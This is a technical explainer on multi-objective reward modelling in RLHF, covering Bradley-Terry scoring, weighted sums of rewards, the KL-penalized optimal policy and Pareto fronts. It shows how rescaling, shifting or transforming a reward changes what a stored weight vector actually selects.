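# How the scale and normalization of reward models determine what a weight vector means

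## Reward models, weights and trade-offs

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is in some respect. Developers use it to score a language model's responses during training, which makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because the reward model learns its scores from human judgements. Developers who care about several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, can train a reward model for each, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. The list of weights is called a weight vector. How much each quality influences training depends on the scores as well as the weights, and the scores have no natural unit, so the weights alone don't show which qualities take priority.

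### How comparisons train a reward model

Few people could say whether a response deserves 6.3 or 6.8, but most can say which of two responses they prefer. Annotators therefore see one prompt with two responses and pick one. The usual way of turning such picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds up from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength p. The chance that item i beats item j is then p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as e^r, where r can be any number, the formula for two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x becomes:

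P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference between two responses' scores equals the log-odds that an annotator prefers the first response. If the scores are equal, the annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead means the annotator prefers the first response about 73 per cent of the time, and a two-point lead about 88 per cent.

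To build the scorer, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. For each human comparison, they compute the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) and adjust the model to reduce it. The loss is about 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and about 1.31 when it scores one point lower, and the correction is stronger in the second case. The result is a helpfulness model if annotators judged helpfulness, or a harmlessness model if they judged which response did less harm.

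The formula uses only the differences between scores. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any predicted preference. A helpfulness score of 2.4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score from the same model.

### From several scores to one

Training needs a single number to push upwards, and the common way to get one is a weighted sum:

w·r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_N r_N(x, y)

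Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door without the key. A detailed answer scores 2.0 for helpfulness and −1.0 for harmlessness. A cautious answer, which mostly recommends a locksmith, scores 0.5 and 1.5. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the detailed answer wins by 1.1 to 0.8. With equal weights, the cautious answer wins by 1.0 to 0.5. The two answers tie at a helpfulness weight of 0.625, which depends only on the four scores. If the harmlessness model had spread its scores more widely, the tie would have come at a higher helpfulness weight.

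Researchers usually require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a method for adjusting one language model to many weightings, does this. One reason is that fixing the total removes a redundant number. Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every weighted sum by ten and leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking. With two rewards, a single number is then enough, and a designer can present it as a slider.

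### The KL penalty and the policy it produces

If training pursued the weighted sum and nothing else, the language model would drift towards whatever text happens to score highest, including text that exploits the reward models' mistakes. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. "Policy" here means a language model regarded as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and the reference policy is normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, the objective is:

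maximize over π: E[w·r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average weighted reward of the policy's own responses. The positive coefficient β determines how strongly the objective penalizes departure from the reference.

This problem has an exact solution, and Lambert derives it in a few steps. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. Dividing the objective by −β turns the task into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − w·r/β. Apart from a term that does not depend on π, that average is itself a KL divergence, between π and the distribution obtained by multiplying π_ref by exp(w·r/β) and rescaling the result to sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore:

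π_w(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(w·r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the rescaling factor, which makes the probabilities of all responses to prompt x add up to one. Each response's probability rises or falls from its reference value according to its weighted score. Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute in practice, so developers train a network to approximate the solution.

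To see the effect of β, suppose the reference policy gives the two answers about the locked door equal probability. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the detailed answer leads by 0.3. With β at 10, the optimal policy picks it 51 per cent of the time, barely above the reference policy's 50 per cent. With β at 1 the figure is 57 per cent, and with β at 0.1 it is 95 per cent. When β is large, the policy stays near the reference whatever the weights are, but as β shrinks, even slight differences in the weighted sum come to determine almost every choice.

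β can be too high or too low. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* with a request for instructions for making a fake credit card. They blended a reference model with its aligned version while generating text, which approximates retraining at another β. The reference model alone gave the instructions. The aligned model, at its original β, advised strongly against the idea. At the equivalent of a tenth of that β, the output still warned the user, but its words began to run together. This is a single illustrative prompt, but the paper also describes an earlier summarization experiment in which human-rated quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference.

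The KL term also gives a firmer reason for making weights sum to one. The solution depends on the weights and β only through the ratio w·r/β, so weights of 1.4 and 0.6 with β at 0.2 produce the same policy as weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with β at 0.1. Unless the total is fixed, both the weights and β control how strongly training optimizes the reward. Fixing the total at one lets β set the overall strength and the weights set the balance between rewards.

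Liu and colleagues work out a further consequence. Let π_i be the optimal policy for reward i alone, at the same β. The optimal policy for the weighted sum is then proportional to

π_ref^(1 − Σw_i) · π₁^(w₁) · π₂^(w₂) · … · π_N^(w_N)

When the weights sum to one, the exponent on the reference policy is zero, leaving a weighted geometric average of the specialist policies. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a closed form of this kind in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. They combine the predictions of separately trained models token by token, so changing the weights requires no new training.

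### The Pareto front

So far the weights have ranked single responses. Their effect on a whole policy is easiest to see on a graph that shows each policy as a point, with average helpfulness on the horizontal axis and average harmlessness on the vertical. Some policies are inferior because another policy scores higher on both rewards. The rest form the Pareto front, which *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon et al., 2023) defines as the set of solutions for which no alternative improves one reward without sacrificing another. The front runs along the upper right edge of the points, from very helpful but rather harmful policies at the lower right to very safe but rather unhelpful ones at the upper left.

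A weight vector selects a point on this edge. All dots with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the line falls 7 units of harmlessness for every 3 units of helpfulness. If the line moves outwards with its slope fixed, the last dot it touches has the highest weighted sum, and that dot's pair of average rewards is the trade-off point for those weights. More weight on harmlessness makes the line flatter, so it touches the edge higher up.

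A made-up set of six policies, with the KL penalty left out, shows how loosely weights and outcomes can correspond:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at 0.7 / 0.3 | Sum at 0.3 / 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.10 | 0.90 |
| Q | 2.5 | 1.5 | **2.20** | 1.80 |
| R | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| S | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.80 | **2.20** |
| T | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| U | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 1.15 |

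Policy U is not on the Pareto front, because Q beats it on both rewards. Policy Q has the highest weighted sum at every helpfulness weight between 0.5 and 0.75, so users at 0.55 and 0.74 get the same behaviour. Moving from 0.74 to 0.76 switches the choice to P and loses all of Q's harmlessness. Policy R is on the front, but a user can't select it with any weight vector, because it lies in a concave part of the front between Q and S, and one of those two always has a higher weighted sum.

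The KL penalty smooths out such jumps in the ideal solution, because the probabilities in π_w change gradually with the weights. A larger β also moves the trade-off point back towards the rewards that the reference policy earns, so the same weights give different points at different values of β. *Projection Optimization* (2025) subtracts the penalty from each of a policy's average rewards. When the weights sum to one, the weighted sum of these penalized rewards equals the training objective.

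Researchers trace real fronts by trying many weightings. Rame and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to summarize news, with one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy, and ran separate trainings at different mixtures of the two. Because every mixture requires a full training run, they also tested a method that takes less compute, which trains one specialist model per reward and then averages the specialists' parameters in the desired proportions. This produced a front with much the same shape as the one from training on each mixture. Yang and colleagues similarly plotted harmlessness against helpfulness and labeled each point with its weight. The weight on such a plot identifies a point on that particular curve.

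### Who chooses the weights

In many systems the developer chooses the weights. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) observes that the "reward" in many RLHF deployments is a weighted combination of criteria such as helpfulness, truthfulness and style, and that training commits the model to one set of weights. When β is small, the model concentrates on the responses that are best under those weights and does worse under other weights, unless the same responses are best under both. Developers can also vary the weights during development to choose between trade-offs. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), raising the weight on helpfulness while holding the other weights fixed made the trained model more helpful but also more harmful. Rame and colleagues object to fixing the weights before training because it gives the decision to engineers and makes it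 less transparent.

Other systems let the user set the weights after training. *One Model for All* (2026) describes a single model that accepts one weight for harmlessness and another for helpfulness. One example compares it with the method of Yang and colleagues, with both set to 0.91 for harmlessness and 0.09 for helpfulness. When asked for the real identity of the comic-book hero Green Arrow, one model simply named Oliver Queen, while the other gave the same name but said it was not certain and told the user to check. The same weights can therefore come with different behavior in different systems, though a single prompt is not enough to tell which model follows them more faithfully.

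A large change in the weights does not always produce a large change in the answer. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), whose method uses no separate reward models, compares harmlessness weights of 0.8 and 0.5 on a question about repairing a friendship. Both answers gave the same core advice, to apologize, listen and change, and differed mainly in tone. The weight can matter much more when users request harmful material. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) warns that users who can lower the harmlessness weight may get more harmful responses, and advises developers to test the available settings and restrict them where necessary.

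*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers weights from a user's choices, because people may find it easier to choose between two outputs than to put numbers on their priorities. The method estimates the weights that would make the user's choices likely, given how the two outputs differed on each reward. It also needs the sum-to-one rule, because without it the method could not distinguish larger weights from a more decisive user. The estimated weights are uncertain, and they describe the user only in terms of the rewards that the researchers supplied.

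Suppose a company's database lists a person's weights as "0.7 helpfulness, 0.3 harmlessness". The person may have moved a slider until the answers seemed right, accepted a developer's default, or picked the response they preferred in each of forty pairs while an algorithm calculated the weights. The entry doesn't include the reward models, the units of their scores, β or the reference policy. From the entry alone, a developer can't tell how the weights were set or what trade-off the person wants.

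## How rescaling or shifting a reward changes what the same weights select

Suppose the company that stored "0.7 helpfulness, 0.3 harmlessness" keeps those weights but replaces its harmlessness model with one that ranks responses identically and gives scores twice as large. For the locked-door prompt, the detailed answer now scores 2.0 for helpfulness and −2.0 for harmlessness, and the cautious answer scores 0.5 and 3.0. The weighted sums are 0.8 and 1.25, so the cautious answer wins, although the detailed answer won under the old model. Papers commonly present weights as priorities. *Meta-Aligner* (2026), for example, introduces each weight as a number that "indicates the relative importance" of its objective. In this case, the model's behaviour has changed even though the person's priorities and the weights have not.

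### The rescaling rule

Suppose a developer replaces each reward r_i with r_i′ = a_i·r_i + b_i, where the scale a_i is positive and the shift b_i is any constant. With weights w_i′ on the new rewards, the weighted sum is:

Σ w_i′ r_i′ = Σ (w_i′ a_i) r_i + Σ w_i′ b_i

The last term is the same for every response, so it can't affect which response wins. The rest is a weighted sum of the old rewards with multipliers w_i′a_i. It matches the original sum if each multiplier equals the original weight, which gives the rule:

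w_i′ = w_i / a_i

A reward whose numbers double needs half the weight. The ranking still depends only on the ratios between the weights.

The nominal weight is the number that a user or developer writes down. The effective weight is the multiplier on the reward in fixed baseline units, here w_i′a_i. After the company's change, harmlessness has a nominal weight of 0.3 and an effective weight of 0.6, measured in the old model's points. The ratio of two effective weights is an exchange rate, the amount of one reward that offsets one unit of another in the weighted sum. One point of helpfulness used to offset 2.33 points of harmlessness (0.7/0.3). It now offsets 1.17 of the old points (0.7/0.6). Those 1.17 old points equal 2.33 new points, so someone who computes the exchange rate from the nominal weights gets 2.33 both times and will miss the change unless they also check the units.

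Composite indicators, which combine many variables into one score, have a similar problem. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) examined six of them, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. It found that the share of the variation in the overall score that each variable accounted for often differed greatly from the variable's declared importance. That share depends on how widely the variables spread and how they correlate, whereas an effective weight is only a multiplier. A reward can therefore have the intended effective weight but influence few choices because its scores hardly vary.

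A wrong effective weight can also go unnoticed. In the earlier table of six policies, Q wins at every helpfulness weight between 0.5 and 0.75. If the stated weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and the harmlessness scores double, the effective weights become 0.7 and 0.6, or 0.54 and 0.46 when rescaled to sum to 1, and Q still wins. If the scores triple, the rescaled weights become 0.44 and 0.56, and policy S wins instead, with one point less helpfulness. A developer who tested only the doubled scores might conclude that the units don't matter.

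Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, demonstrated the effect with a simulated agent that chooses among three actions and receives two rewards. With equal weights, the agent learned to go up. With 0.9 on the first reward it went right, and with 0.9 on the second it went left. They then multiplied the first reward by 20. The agent now went right both at equal weights and at weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which were supposed to favour the second reward. The rescaling had turned the first reward's nominal weight of 0.1 into an effective weight of 2.0, against 0.9 for the second. Restoring the original balance between the two would have required weights of about 0.0055 and 0.9945.

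The training algorithm in that experiment limits how far each update may move the policy, so the overall size of the weighted reward has no effect on the result, and the change in behaviour came only from the altered balance. In a harder task, a simulated humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. When the researchers made the energy penalty ten times larger, the policies trained on weighted sums no longer ran well. Abdolmaleki and colleagues conclude that choosing sensible weights requires knowing the scale of each reward. Their method replaces the weights with a limit on how far each reward may move the policy, and in the three-action task it learned the same behaviour before and after the multiplication.

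### A worked example on a smooth front

With a smooth Pareto front, we can calculate exactly how far the trade-off point moves. Suppose there is no KL penalty and the best attainable policies have average rewards on the quarter circle r₁² + r₂² = 1, with both rewards non-negative. As before, the selected point is where a line of equal weighted sum touches the front. A tangent to a circle is perpendicular to the radius at the point of contact, so r₁ and r₂ are in the same ratio as their effective weights, w₁ and w₂. The selected point is therefore (w₁, w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²).

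Now suppose someone records reward 2 in units that make its numbers three times larger:

| Nominal weights | Recorded reward 2 | Effective weights | Selected point in old units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | r₂ | 0.5, 0.5 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 3r₂ | 0.5, 1.5 | (0.32, 0.95) |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 3r₂ | 0.75, 0.75 | (0.71, 0.71) |

The unchanged weights now select a policy with less than half the original reward 1. The policies are the same in every row, and only the recorded values of their second reward differ. The rescaling rule gives corrected weights of 0.5 and 0.167, or 0.75 and 0.25 when normalized to sum to one. These weights select the original point, although they look like a strong preference for reward 1.

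### What forcing the weights to sum to one does to β

The effective weights in the last row are 0.75 each instead of the original 0.5, because making the corrected weights sum to one multiplied the whole reward by 1.5. This makes no difference without a KL penalty, but with one it has the same effect as dividing β by 1.5, so the policy moves further from the reference policy even though the exchange rate is correct.

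Suppose again that the reference policy gives the two locked-door answers equal probability. With equal weights, the cautious answer leads by 0.5, and at β = 1 the optimal policy picks it 62 per cent of the time. If the harmlessness scores triple and the developer changes the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, the lead grows to 0.75 and the probability of the cautious answer rises to 68 per cent. Raising β to 1.5 returns that probability to 62 per cent.

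In general, let S = Σ w_i/a_i, the sum of the corrected weights before normalization. Dividing each corrected weight by S gives w_i/(a_i S), and these weights sum to one, but they recover the original policy only if β is also divided by S. In this example S is 2/3, so β is multiplied by 1.5. If rescaling makes a reward's values smaller, S can exceed one, in which case β must decrease. A developer can avoid this calculation by leaving the corrected weights at 0.5 and 0.167 and keeping β unchanged.

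### Why a shift cancels

Adding a constant to a reward needs no correction, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. This matters because Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the constant for each prompt. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the training loss stays the same if every response to one prompt gains two points and every response to another loses five. Two harmlessness models can therefore predict the same human choices and still give the same response very different scores.

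To see why the shift cancels, replace each r_i(x, y) with r_i(x, y) + b_i(x), where b_i(x) may depend on the prompt x but not on the response y. The weighted sum gains w·b(x). In the formula for the optimal policy, the numerator becomes:

π_ref(y | x) · exp((w·r(x, y) + w·b(x)) / β) = exp(w·b(x) / β) · π_ref(y | x) · exp(w·r(x, y) / β)

The factor exp(w·b(x)/β) is the same for every response to the prompt, so it also multiplies Z(x), the sum of the numerators. The factor cancels in the division, and every response keeps its old probability, whatever the weights are.

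Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) extends their method from a single reward to several objectives and relies on the same result. The result carries over because a weighted sum of prompt-only shifts is itself a prompt-only shift.

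The argument also holds for penalties other than KL. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) defines the training objective with an arbitrary penalty for departing from the reference policy. A prompt-only shift adds the average of w·b(x) over prompts to that objective. This amount is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. On a graph of average rewards, the whole front moves without changing shape.

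A quantity added to a reward cancels only if it is the same for every response to a given prompt. A bonus for short answers differs between responses, so it can change which one is selected. Scale factors that vary by prompt don't cancel either. If the harmlessness model's scores vary twice as widely on medical questions as on cooking questions, the same nominal weight gives harmlessness twice the effective weight on the medical ones.

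### When a shift does matter

Shifts cancel because the weighted rewards are simply added together. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists several other ways to combine rewards for language models, some of which are sensitive to shifts. One is Tchebycheff scalarization, which measures how far each reward falls short of a target, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

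With equal weights and a target of 4.0 on both rewards, this method selects policy R from the earlier table. R scores 1.9 on both rewards, so its largest shortfall is 2.1, against 2.5 for Q and S. No weighted sum could select R. If the developer adds one point to every harmlessness score but leaves the target unchanged, Q scores 2.5 on both rewards. Its largest shortfall drops to 1.5, so the method selects Q. If the developer also raises the harmlessness target to 5.0, the method selects R again.

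Thresholds have the same problem. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average harmlessness is at least 1.5. Of the six policies, that is Q. If a new harmlessness model adds 1.5 to every score, policy P also meets the threshold and is selected for its higher helpfulness of 3.0, even though its harmlessness is zero on the old model's scale. The same source lists Lagrangian relaxation, a method that can enforce a threshold by adjusting a reward's weight during training until the policy meets it. Shifting the scores changes the weight at which this adjustment stops.

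A shift can also change a reward's effective weight if scores are normalized by dividing them by their mean. Suppose two responses score 1.5 and 2.5. Dividing by their mean of 2 makes the gap between them 0.5. If both scores were eight points higher, the mean would be 10 and the gap only 0.1, so the reward would have a fifth of the effective weight. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation avoids this problem. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that a training method of this type ranks responses identically after any positive rescaling and shift of each reward.

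### Nonlinear transformations and the derivative rule

Developers sometimes apply a nonlinear function to a reward, for instance to flatten very high scores. The new reward is g_i(r_i), where g_i is strictly increasing. If r_i measures helpfulness, the more helpful of two responses still scores higher on helpfulness, but their ranking by the weighted sum of rewards can change, because one point of the original helpfulness score may now add more to the sum at one level than at another.

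Close to any particular level r_i*, a smooth curve is nearly a straight line:

g_i(r_i) ≈ g_i(r_i*) + g_i′(r_i*) · (r_i − r_i*)

Here g_i′ is the derivative, or slope, of the curve. Near that level, the transformation acts like a rescaling by g_i′(r_i*) together with a shift. The effective weight is therefore the nominal weight times the slope, and the rescaling rule becomes the derivative rule:

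w_i′ = w_i / g_i′(r_i*)

Since the slope varies along the curve, so does the correction. To see by how much, let each point on the quarter circle now stand for a single response, and suppose an engineer squares reward 2 to emphasize high scores. The slope of r₂² is 2r₂. At the point (0.71, 0.71) it equals 1.41, so the rule divides the weight on reward 2 by 1.41. The last column below applies this one correction to other starting weights as well:

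| Original weights | Original point | Slope of r₂² there | Correct new weights | Point if the divisor is always 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.63 | 0.65, 0.35 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 0.5, 0.5 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0.59, 0.41 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 0.25, 0.75 | (0.32, 0.95) | 1.90 | 0.39, 0.61 | (0.24, 0.97) |

A user who started with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 needs more weight on reward 2, because squaring shrinks differences between low scores. The correction calculated for the middle point reduces that weight instead, and the user gets none of reward 2. A developer storing many users' weights would need a separate correction for each trade-off point.

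The derivative rule also doesn't guarantee that the weights it recommends will single out the intended point. It makes a line of equal weighted sum touch the transformed front there, but other points may score as high or higher. If the engineer squares both rewards, for example, the quarter circle becomes a straight line, since the two squares always add up to one. At (0.71, 0.71), squaring has the same slope for both rewards, so the rule recommends equal weights, and every point on the front ties. Any other weights select one of the two ends, so no weight vector singles out the middle point.

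In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give a single-reward example in which annotators would prefer one response to a reference answer 99 per cent of the time and another response 99.9 per cent of the time. With β at 1, training on the raw Bradley-Terry scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. A log-sigmoid transformation, which flattens scores above the reference answer's, keeps the responses in the same order but reduces this factor to 1.01. The slope of the transformed reward is 0.01 at the first response and 0.001 at the second, so in this region a nominal weight of one acts like a weight of a hundredth or less. Wang and colleagues also note that any nonlinear transformation is sensitive to the prompt-only shift that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined, because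 the shift decides which part of the curve a response falls on. They therefore subtract the reference answer's score before applying the transformation.

### What the data leave undetermined

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general theory of which changes to a reward function leave a given policy or set of preference data exactly as it was. If a change doesn't affect the data, no amount of that data is enough to determine which version of the reward is the true one. The ambiguity is harmless if the change doesn't affect the resulting policy either.

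One of the policies they study chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their value, much as π_w does. At a fixed temperature, which corresponds to β, potential shaping does not change this policy. Potential shaping adds to the reward a quantity based on the state after an action and subtracts one based on the state before it. If a whole response counts as a single action that ends the episode, only the subtraction remains. It depends on the prompt alone, so it is again the prompt-only shift. Multiplying the reward by a positive number does change this policy, though it would not change one that simply maximizes average reward.

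The theorems concern a single reward, so their result on scaling only partly applies to a weighted sum of several. Multiplying every reward by three triples the sum and leaves the maximizing policy unchanged, but multiplying only one of them by three can change which policy maximizes the sum.

Skalse and colleagues also compare two kinds of preference data. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, then with unlimited data the frequencies of their choices reveal the sizes of the differences between scores. This result depends heavily on the assumed form of people's errors. If people always choose the higher-scoring option, the data reveal only the order. Even with a single reward, the order may not be enough to determine which policy is better, because policies are compared by their average scores. A policy that earns 0 or 3 with equal chance averages 1.5 and beats a policy that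 always earns 1. Taking the square root of each score preserves their order but changes the averages to 0.87 and 1, so the second policy now has the higher average.

The ambiguity is worse when a method learns several rewards at once from overall judgements. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) consider annotators who may call one option better, call the two equal, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect. Because the annotators never say which respect, the learned rewards can be mixtures of the true ones. If the learned rewards r′ equal A·r, where r is the vector of true rewards and A is a matrix, then w·r′ = (Aᵀw)·r, so weights w on the learned rewards act as weights Aᵀw on the true ones. The rescaling rule covers the special case in which A only scales each reward separately.

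For d rewards, the effective weights in their model are:

w̃ = 1/d + c · Uᵀ(w − 1/d)

Here 1/d stands for the vector of equal weights, c is an unknown positive scale, and U is an unknown rotation or reflection that leaves equal weights unchanged. With two rewards, U can at most swap them. If U doesn't swap them and c is 0.5, nominal weights of 0.9 and 0.1 act as 0.7 and 0.3. With three rewards, U can be a half-turn, and if c is 1, the nominal weights (1, 0, 0) act as (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). A user who put all the weight on the first learned reward would train the model to do worse on the first true one. Developers who collect separate judgements for each quality and train a reward model on each set avoid this mixing, but they still have to find out how large one point is on each scale.

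## Finding out what one point of reward means

What a point means depends on how the reward model learned to score. In a Bradley-Terry model, one point is one unit of log-odds. Each extra point between two responses to the same prompt multiplies the odds that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one by e, or about 2.72:

| Score difference | Odds of preference | Share preferring the higher-scoring response |
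|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

The conversion also runs backwards. If a share p of annotators prefers one response, the gap should be ln(p / (1 − p)).

The two locked-door answers differ by 1.5 points of helpfulness and 2.5 points of harmlessness. If these gaps are log-odds, 82 per cent of annotators would find the detailed answer more helpful and 92 per cent would find the cautious one less harmful. The company's replacement harmlessness model doubled the harmlessness gap to 5 points, which implies 99.3 per cent. If both harmlessness models learned from the same kind of annotators, at least one is wrong, and new comparisons could show which.

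Leaderboards often put the same quantity on the chess Elo scale. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives the conversion as 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points per unit of log-odds. Each separate fit has its own zero, so the difference between ratings from two fits is meaningless.

### A unit made of disagreement

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work out which assumptions lead to this unit. They assume that each response has a fixed true value, and that each annotator misjudges it by some personal amount and picks the response that seems better. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between an annotator's two errors has a standard logistic distribution, which sets the unit by fixing the standard deviation at about 1.8. If annotators' errors were twice as large, the formula would stay the same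 and every gap between scores would halve. Assuming a standard normal distribution instead would also change the unit, and a one-point gap would mean 84 per cent preference rather than 73.

A point therefore measures quality relative to how much annotators disagree, which is a poor guide to how much that quality matters to anyone. Suppose 95 per cent of annotators agree on which of two answers has fewer spelling mistakes, but only 73 per cent agree on which of two answers about a drug dose is safer. The spelling gap is three points and the safety gap is one. With equal weights, the spelling gap counts three times as much as the safety gap, even for a user who cares far more about the dose.

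### The level that comparisons leave open

The prompt-only shift C(x) affects neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, but it makes individual scores hard to interpret. Suppose two answers about the locked door score 5.0 and 6.0, and two answers about a recipe score −2.0 and −1.0. The comparisons give no reason to think the door answers are better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also points out that applying σ to a single Bradley-Terry score does not give the probability that the response is good.

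The network still has to give every prompt some level. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, it was 34 to 64 per cent for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. For five of the six models, a cut-off chosen to keep the top 30 per cent of responses in one half of an older set, HelpSteer, kept 46 to 60 per cent of HelpSteer2. Three of the six were trained on ratings, which do constrain the level, so C(x) can't be the whole explanation.

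These levels evidently carry some information about which prompts have good answers. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimate of each prompt's mean score and again kept the top 30 per cent of HelpSteer responses, the average human rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the Bradley-Terry loss does nothing to preserve that information, so a retrained model may assign different levels and fit the comparisons equally well. Training on comparisons between responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues also study, would fix the levels relative to one another.

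### Scores that don't come from comparisons

A weighted sum often mixes Bradley-Terry scores with other kinds of number:

| Source of the score | What one point is | Does the level mean anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | One unit of log-odds between two responses to a prompt | No |
| Regression on ratings | One step on the annotators' rating scale | Yes |
| Classifier probability | The whole distance from 0 to 100 per cent | Yes, if the probabilities are accurate |
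| Binary rule check | The difference between failing and passing | Yes |
| Token count | One token, a word or part of a word | Yes |

For regression, annotators rate each response separately, and the model learns to predict the rating. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to predict ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity while also learning a Bradley-Terry score. The ratings and the Bradley-Terry score are in different units. Steps on the rating scale may also differ in size, since annotators may treat the move from 3 to 4 as smaller than the move from 0 to 1. Squared-error training also pushes predictions toward the average when ratings are hard to predict. If annotators split evenly between 1 and 3, the best prediction is 2, so a model that predicts ratings poorly tends to bunch its scores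 together.

A rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.4 units of log-odds, while an equal rise from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.5. Wang and colleagues therefore put such classifiers' scores on the log-odds scale, where zero means an even chance that a response is good. Even then, one point is a change in the odds that a single response is good, whereas a Bradley-Terry point is a change in the odds that it beats another.

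The probabilities may also be wrong. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators and found them all overconfident. The best-fitting correction divided each model's log-odds by a constant, which ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 across models. A stated 99 per cent becomes 85 per cent with the smallest divisor and 62 per cent with the largest. The correction doesn't change how any one model ranks items, so a developer who looks only at the ranking won't notice the overconfidence.

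A binary check has a clear unit, one point for a pass, but the spread of its scores depends on the language model. *p1* (2026) describes such a reward as 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p is the proportion of responses that pass. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half the responses pass and about 0.1 when 99 per cent do. As training pushes p towards 1, the check separates fewer responses, although a pass is still worth exactly one point.

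Token counts have the opposite problem, because two responses can differ by several hundred points. Estimating the effect of length on people's choices puts it on a more familiar scale. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does this for features of presentation, using votes from a French site where people compare chatbots. It adds the difference in each feature, measured in standard deviations, to a Bradley-Terry model. If the coefficient for length were 0.2 and a standard deviation were 300 tokens, a response 300 tokens longer than an otherwise equal one would have log-odds of 0.2, or 55 per cent of votes. This coefficient describes an association among voters, and a particular user may want short answers for reasons that those votes don't reflect.

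### Why two versions have different spreads

Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the proportion of pairs that a model ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Doubling every score quadruples the variance but leaves accuracy unchanged. A new version of a reward model can therefore match the old one on every accuracy benchmark even though one point of reward means something different.

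The training labels partly determine how far apart the scores are. A hard label treats the chosen response as certain to win, so the loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. Conflicting comparisons, regularization and the end of training keep the scores finite. A softened label treats the chosen response as, for example, 96 per cent likely to win, and the loss is then lowest at a finite gap. If m is the amount of softening, that gap is ln((1 − m)/m), which is 3.2 points at 4 per cent and 2.2 points at 10 per cent.

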